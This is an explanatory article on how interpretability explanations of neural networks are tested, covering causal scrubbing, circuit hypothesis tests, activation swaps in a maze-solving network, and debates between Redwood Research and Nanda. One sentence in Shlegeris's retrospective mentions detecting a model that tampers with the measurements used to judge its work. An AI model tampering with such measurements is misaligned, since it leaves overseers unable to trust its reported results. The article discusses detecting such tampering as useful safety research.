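The ACDC author saw ACDC as a step for suggesting a hypothesis and causal scrubbing as a later step for testing it. ACDC was slow because it has to test so many edges, and the author expected later work to search over the edges faster by using gradient descent.

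### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out what an ideal circuit should achieve and tests whether published circuits achieve it. There are three criteria:

- **Mechanism preservation:** the circuit alone performs the task as well as the full model.
- **Mechanism localisation:** the model can't perform the task without the circuit.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no redundant edges.

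The study covered six circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model met the criteria, while the ones found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test, but two circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

A hypothesis that includes unnecessary parts can score 100% under causal scrubbing, whereas the minimality criterion in these tests counts those parts against it. A significance test also shows whether a difference could be due to chance, which many circuit studies leave unclear. However, all three criteria concern only which parts of the network are involved, so a researcher could attach the wrong meaning to every head in a circuit and get the same results.

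### Swapping activations between mazes

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested a claim about content. Their network has 3.5 million parameters and chooses moves through a maze containing a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner area. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

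The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these grids and picked out 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. If those channels carry only the cheese's location, their activations should be interchangeable between mazes that have the cheese in the same place.

The researchers measured how often a swap changed the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the new activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The first swap resembles an interchange intervention, because if the claim is true, behaviour should follow the new location. Causal scrubbing uses the second kind of swap.

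The contrast supports the claim, but the 11% shows that the channels also carry something else that affects the move. If 40% counts as no success and zero as complete success, the claim scores 72.5%. Without the two original percentages, that score would be hard to interpret for the same reasons as a middling causal scrubbing score.

The experiment left the rest of the network intact, so it couldn't show whether other channels also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues found evidence that some do. They could steer the network towards a chosen part of the maze by setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. Full causal scrubbing would have tested the other channels directly by resampling them.

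### Other uses

Lawrence Chan listed several further uses in the comments on Redwood's main post. Chan had written a separate implementation to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic and related group operations. The modular arithmetic results held up quite well. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim used tests in the style of causal scrubbing to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles that Stephen Casper had set. Chan also considered Erik Jenner's work on abstractions closely related.

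These are all small models with clearly defined tasks, where a nearly complete explanation is realistic. The modular arithmetic result shows that the test doesn't reject every explanation of a trained network. But Chan gave no score, so readers can't compare the result with Redwood's.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies the method more loosely, to networks that decode speech from brain activity when people speak aloud, mime or imagine speaking. The researchers tested whether a small part of the network's activations is enough to transfer information from one mode to another. In one version, they copied 16 convolutional channels from a donor example in another mode and filled the remaining channels from a second, randomly chosen donor. In the second version, they kept a quarter of the time steps in the recurrent layer, and in the third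 version they kept both the channels and the time steps.

The study calls this causal scrubbing, and it does resample everything that is replaceable under the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is only about which region matters, and it includes no interpretation graph that breaks the calculation into steps. A good result would therefore support a claim about location, as in path patching. When a recent paper uses the name, it helps to check which swaps the researchers made.

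Other papers describe the method without making it their main test. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents causal scrubbing as a way to check whether a proposed structure is sufficient to explain a network's behaviour. On LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, the causal scrubbing tag had only seven posts as of October 2026. Four came from Redwood Research's original sequence, and the newest was about two years old. Users add tags by hand and papers don't appear there, so the tag undercounts how often the method is used, but it shows that little discussion continued.

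### Shlegeris's retrospective and Chan's reply

Buck Shlegeris later reviewed the work in a comment on Redwood Research's main post. The comment links to a dialogue published on 1 December 2023, so he wrote it that month or later. It was probably part of LessWrong's annual review of 2022 posts, which took place that winter.

Shlegeris called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution and still considered its measure of how much an explanation covers the most reasonable one by a large margin. But he thought its main value was in its negative results. Induction heads had turned out to be more complicated than many people claimed, and the indirect-object results were mediocre. These findings persuaded Redwood to abandon interpretability, which Shlegeris was glad about. They had little influence on anyone else, however, so he judged the overall impact fairly low.

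The review gives three likely reasons why few people built on the method:

- It is moderately annoying to implement.
- It makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. Shlegeris thought the explanations looked bad because they really were unimpressive.
- Interpretability researchers don't focus much on checking whether explanations are faithful, and Redwood failed to persuade many of them that a low score means an explanation is importantly unfaithful.

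Shlegeris guessed that a simpler method couldn't have done the same job. The aim was to give a whole explanation a single number, which seemed to require making every permitted swap at once.

Shlegeris believed that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and expected that nobody would. If so, measuring faithfulness has little practical value. Shlegeris wished that Redwood had never tried to produce such explanations, and recommended judging methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks. Examples include weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that people use to judge its work.

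Chan agreed that the work was a solid contribution but pointed to uses of the method on small models as evidence of some follow-up. Chan also agreed about incentives, attributing the low uptake partly to the test repeatedly finding explanations unfaithful or incomplete. Shlegeris accepted that the method had been used on small models.

The full retrospective concludes more than the negative results justify. The results show that a few explanations from 2022 left out a lot and that researchers could raise the induction score considerably by adding detail, but not that faithful explanations of larger models are impossible. The prediction may be right, but it rests mostly on Shlegeris's judgement about how complicated those models are.

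One commenter asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism also applied to circuits without labels, which might still be useful if they identified the part of a model that does a task. Another commenter, who had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits, replied that Shlegeris meant explanations a person could fully understand. ACDC and similar searches could therefore be useful even if Shlegeris is right about explanations.

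### Is the bar too high?

Nanda welcomed causal scrubbing when it came out but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a genuine circuit. The disagreement continued a year later in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), where Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated how much of a model's performance an explanation needs to recover.

Nanda suggested that some of the missing performance might come from clumsy ablations. Mean ablation can change the scale of the activations that later layers receive, and resampling can insert strange information. The model may also rely on one head to partly cancel another. A participant on the Redwood side questioned why the result didn't just mean that the explanation was wrong in an important way, since a true explanation should pass the test.

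The Redwood side has the better argument about what a failure means. In the three-number example, the hypothesis with the correct threshold scores 100% however many swaps the test makes. If one head partly cancels another, an explanation that treats the two as independent has left out a fact about the network. But Nanda's point matters for judging how serious a failure is. An explanation could miss a dozen small interactions of this type, score poorly, and still describe the main mechanism correctly.

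Nanda was also open to retraining the rest of the model around an explanation, which could avoid the disruption that ablation causes. But this would change what the test measures, because a retrained network might learn to make up for whatever the explanation lacks.

The Redwood side argued in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that an explanation may need to recover about 99% of a model's performance. GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement in loss over a mean-ablated model. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore recover most of the performance without covering anything GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 small, and the dangerous abilities might lie in the part left unexplained. The speaker roughly estimated, but wanted to double-check, that recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

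Nanda found this compelling but doubted that the threshold was so high. Much of the difference between two generations of models may come from a few crucial cases that only the newer model gets right. An explanation could cover those cases and still miss many dull heuristics elsewhere. This is a good reason to choose the dataset carefully, because an average over ordinary text gives these crucial cases very little weight.

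Nanda said the best example of an explanation tested on ordinary text was the account of an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. When earlier layers predict that a word from the text will be repeated, this head lowers that word's probability. Restricting the head to that behaviour recovered 77% of its effect on the loss, but testing a more specific account of what determines where it attends recovered only 30–40%. Adding claims about the mechanism also lowered the score in the parentheses study.

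By the time of a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer expected the field to reverse-engineer models completely and saw it as one useful tool among many for AI safety. This view is closer to Shlegeris's than Nanda's was in the 2023 debate, although Nanda remained much more optimistic than Shlegeris about the field's value.

### What recent papers report

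Causal scrubbing is now more widely known than used. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists it and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. It also reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Causal scrubbing measures loss recovered rather than variance explained, so a typical circuit would not necessarily score 60–80% on it.

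Many researchers use activation patching instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it the basic tool for turning a circuit hypothesis into a causal test. The researcher copies one activation from a run on a prompt that produces the behaviour into a run on a corrupted prompt, then checks whether the behaviour returns. This takes few runs and works well for finding important components. But success shows only that the activation carries relevant information. It does not show what that information is or how much of the behaviour depends on other parts of the network.

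*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) lists causal scrubbing among several powerful tools that researchers have rarely applied to foundational questions. But it instead uses activation patching across GPT-2's 12 layers to study how the model processes sentiment.

Another option is to test a method on a problem whose answer is known. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes causal scrubbing as a higher standard than ordinary patching, but tests its own method on sequences from a random process whose hidden states the experimenters specify. They can check whether the states recovered from a transformer follow the right transitions on new data, and whether an untrained transformer does just as well. This avoids arguments about what a score of 70% means, though success on an artificial process doesn't guarantee that the method works on ordinary text.

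Papers on circuits in language models commonly report faithfulness under zero, mean or resampling ablation, and often check whether the circuit is complete. Some of the 2026 work discussed earlier goes further and compares several ablations or counts how many of the model's errors a circuit reproduces. These checks address weaknesses in average scores, but they mostly test a set of components and seldom test the meanings researchers give those components.

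### Calls to state the causal claim

Two position papers from 2026 argue that better scores alone won't solve the problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how ten prominent papers support causal claims about neural networks. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its claims, although six partly discussed them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three distinguished them only partly. The only two that fully distinguished them were about the failures of such scores.

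Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the results don't show how common the problem is. A second audit had two coders and found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show a section in the body of a paper.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant circuit, and the metric captures the property of interest. Causal scrubbing tests the first by resampling everything outside the hypothesis. It still relies on the other two, because new combinations of activations can trigger unusual behaviour and an average loss can hide errors that cancel out.

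Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, explain how the evidence supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper on causality and generalisation, focus on the match between claim and evidence. They use a ladder of three types of question, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

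1. **Association:** can someone predict refusal from certain activations?
2. **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
3. **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that only this circuit could produce the behaviour or that the result will hold on other prompts.

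Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. They compare these explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

A causal scrubbing report could meet these requests quite easily. In the three-number example, the quantity is the change in average loss on the 1,000 triples, and the interventions are the swaps that the hypothesis permits. The explanations that the test can't distinguish include "above 3" and "at least 4", since they are equivalent for whole numbers. If the network later received decimals, these two explanations would give different results for 3.5, and the original score would be no reason to prefer either.
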